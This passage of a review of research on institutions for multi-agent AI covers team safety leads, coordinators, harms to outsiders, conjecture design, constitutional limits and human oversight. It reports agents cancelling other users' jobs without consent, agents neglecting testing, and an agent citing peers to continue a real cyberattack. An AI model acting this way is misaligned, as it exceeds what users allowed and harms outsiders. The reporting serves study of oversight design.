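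In teams, agents were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. The next table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team did, in percentage points across all five models. The last column shows how much of this gain remains after accounting for differences in those three steps.

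| Arrangement | Gain | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead helped mainly by restoring the testing and fixing that teams neglected. The document, which the manager wrote and sent to everyone, seems to have made the programmers more cautious without changing how much they tested. Only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. The gain from a group chat was not statistically significant.

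Central oversight worked when the lead had both the duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it. Teams did no better when a manager who could read the code but not edit it reviewed all the work, or when programmers had to report safety concerns to that manager. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible also failed.

The researchers told the manager to appoint the lead and write the document, so the experiment does not show whether a team would have thought of either. They tested only Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly in the news task.

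Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on a law journal's blog, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while companies are already combining agents from different suppliers. If ten such agents write a harmful rule together, an injured outsider may not know whom to sue.

### Separate agents for separate users

The programmers had a common goal, but the agents in Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) each served a different user and had to share something with the others. *Worse Together* compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. The percentages are for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable result, and the third shows the share of patients successfully scheduled.

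| Task | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running research jobs on a shared budget | 30% | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic | 71% | 84% | Fixed instructions on booking |
| Placing a group order or booking | About half the coordinator's rate | – | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

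The coordinator had the advantage of both making all the decisions and having all the information in one place. Its users also had no reason to mislead it, whereas Ruth might have one. The comparison therefore favours a central designer more than a real dispute would.

Some of the teams' failures are also common in human committees. As the teams sharing a research budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when agents could not message each other (81% against 70% on the runs that both versions completed), since they could still read shared patient notes. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

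In three of the four tasks, a shared rule was enough without a leader. With the booking instructions, Opus 5 teams scheduled 95% of patients, more than the coordinator had. When Opus 5 agents merging code knew the order of priority, they did about as well without a lead as with one. In the group orders, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference, but 73% of the runs that had failed succeeded once agents had the rule about reading messages. These results weaken the case for a central decision-maker, but not for a central designer of the rules, because the researchers wrote them all.

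A suitable designer may not exist. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems which arise on their own may have no lead to appoint. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, suggests that applicants working on mechanism design name the real institution that would act as the designer, which much of the theory leaves open.

### People outside the group

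Suppose each of the three users can save 2 by draining boat waste into the river that leaves the lake, but a village downstream would lose 10. The users would vote for the plan unanimously, because together they would gain 6 and the village has no vote. Better procedures inside the group would not help. The VCG rule would also approve the plan, because it adds up only the values that participants report. Members of a cartel likewise make agreements that benefit themselves and harm their customers.

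This is the strongest argument for a central designer, because it applies even if the group is well informed, fair and unanimous. AI agents can also use each other's conduct to excuse their own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on catch all the fish. If nobody penalises the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that making each agent well behaved is necessary but not enough, and that people should work just as hard on the conditions under which agents meet.

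A centre protects outsiders only if it is accountable to them. A council elected by people who live around the lake may care no more about the village than Ruth does. The village needs either its own vote or a body that covers the whole river.

### A calculation that still needs a coordinator

Some methods divide up the calculations and still depend on one central step. Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, study players who act on conjectures, which are beliefs about how others will respond to what they do. In one of their examples, two players share K units of a resource. If they take x₁ and x₂, player i receives

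J_i = ln(x_i) + ln(K − x₁ − x₂).

Suppose K is 12. Without a coordinator, each player takes 4 and receives ln 16, or 2.77. If each took 3, both would receive ln 18, or 2.89. A coordinator can achieve this by persuading each player that the other will always take the same amount as they do. Each then maximises ln(x) + ln(12 − 2x), which gives x = 3. The belief is true when both take 3, but it would be false if either player changed their amount and the other did not. If one player stays at 3, the other can take 4.5 and receive 3.01.

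Players may not trust beliefs that a central body gives them. In the decentralised version, the coordinator therefore tells each player only a target payoff, here ln 18, and the players form their own conjectures. This version scaled well in a coordination game with unequal players, where it gave the best results for groups of 15 or more. In some of the largest groups, the central method found no solution.

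But the target does not determine what the players will do. A player who believes that the other will take 6 − 0.5x also expects to get ln 18, by taking 6. If both players believed this, they would use up the whole resource. Morri and colleagues prove that players reach the intended outcome, but only for the centralised version.

They also acknowledge that they cannot remove the coordinator completely, because somebody has to work out the target. The coordinator must know the players' payoffs to do that. If it knew only the group's overall goal, it could tell that the group had missed it, but not which player was responsible.

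### Fixed limits with local rules inside them

Many proposals have a central authority set the outer limits and let the agents make the other rules within them. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, applies this to buildings where separate agents represent tenants, owners and energy suppliers. A constitution would bind all the agents, regardless of who built them, and would govern how they make lower rules, such as tariffs and temperature ranges. It would be harder to amend than those rules, and something other than the agents would enforce it.

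The enforcer would be a digital twin, a constantly updated computer model of the building, which would check each command before it reached the equipment. If the agents agreed to save money by letting one flat freeze, the twin would block the command. This would protect people who took no part in the negotiation, and it would work even if fines did not deter the agents.

The model can be wrong, for example when sensors drift, and a faulty twin might block a safe command or pass a dangerous one. Ghoroghi therefore wants the model's output to include its uncertainty and reasons, with a way to appeal and obtain a remedy. How hard each level of rule should be to change remains an open question, because a limit that is easy to amend gives no protection, but mistakes in one that is nearly impossible to amend remain in force.

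A limit on results can cover dangers that a limit on actions would miss. A ban on certain kinds of net covers only dangers the council has thought of. If the council instead requires the number of young fish to stay above some level, and lets the users decide how, the limit also covers waste from the boat sheds, which nobody has thought of. If the number fell, the users would still have to find the cause.

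Nested bodies suit problems of different sizes. The three users could set their own fishing days, a committee of neighbouring lakes could align the closed seasons, and a river authority could protect the village. Ostrom recommended such layers, although Cox and colleagues found weaker evidence for them than for her other principles. Requests can also stall at each added layer.

In a third arrangement, the agents draft the rules, since they know where a rule causes them problems, and another body checks the drafts for harm before approving them. Morris-Martin's Oracle, which could veto the synthesisers' drafts, was such a body. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested something similar on teams writing consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. An ethics lead with authority over the team, but outside the normal chain of command, raised the ethical scores of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above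 those of a single agent. An approver must be independent enough to reject a draft and know enough to recognise why it should be rejected.

### How much say humans should keep

Writers who want institutions for AI agents generally want humans to stay in charge, but they disagree about which humans should be in charge and what they should control. *Institutional AI* (2026) would place explicit constraints on agents' roles and incentives so that the agents behave as the "human modellers" prefer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* asks whose values such preferences reflect. It suggests using public consultation and democratic oversight to widen the set of people whose values count.

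*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) focuses on what humans should decide. It warns that an institution can make agents collectively more capable without improving their purposes, and it reserves objectives, priorities and acceptable risks for legitimate human authority. This would leave agents free to work out many of the procedures themselves.

In a 2026 workshop poster, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues allow that capable AI systems may eventually design and run their own institutions. They still think humans should have a say in those institutions' values for as long as humans bear the consequences. By that standard, if Ruth, Tomas and Ines handed the lake's rules over to three software agents, the village downstream would have a claim to be heard, which it might not have if only the modellers'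 preferences counted.
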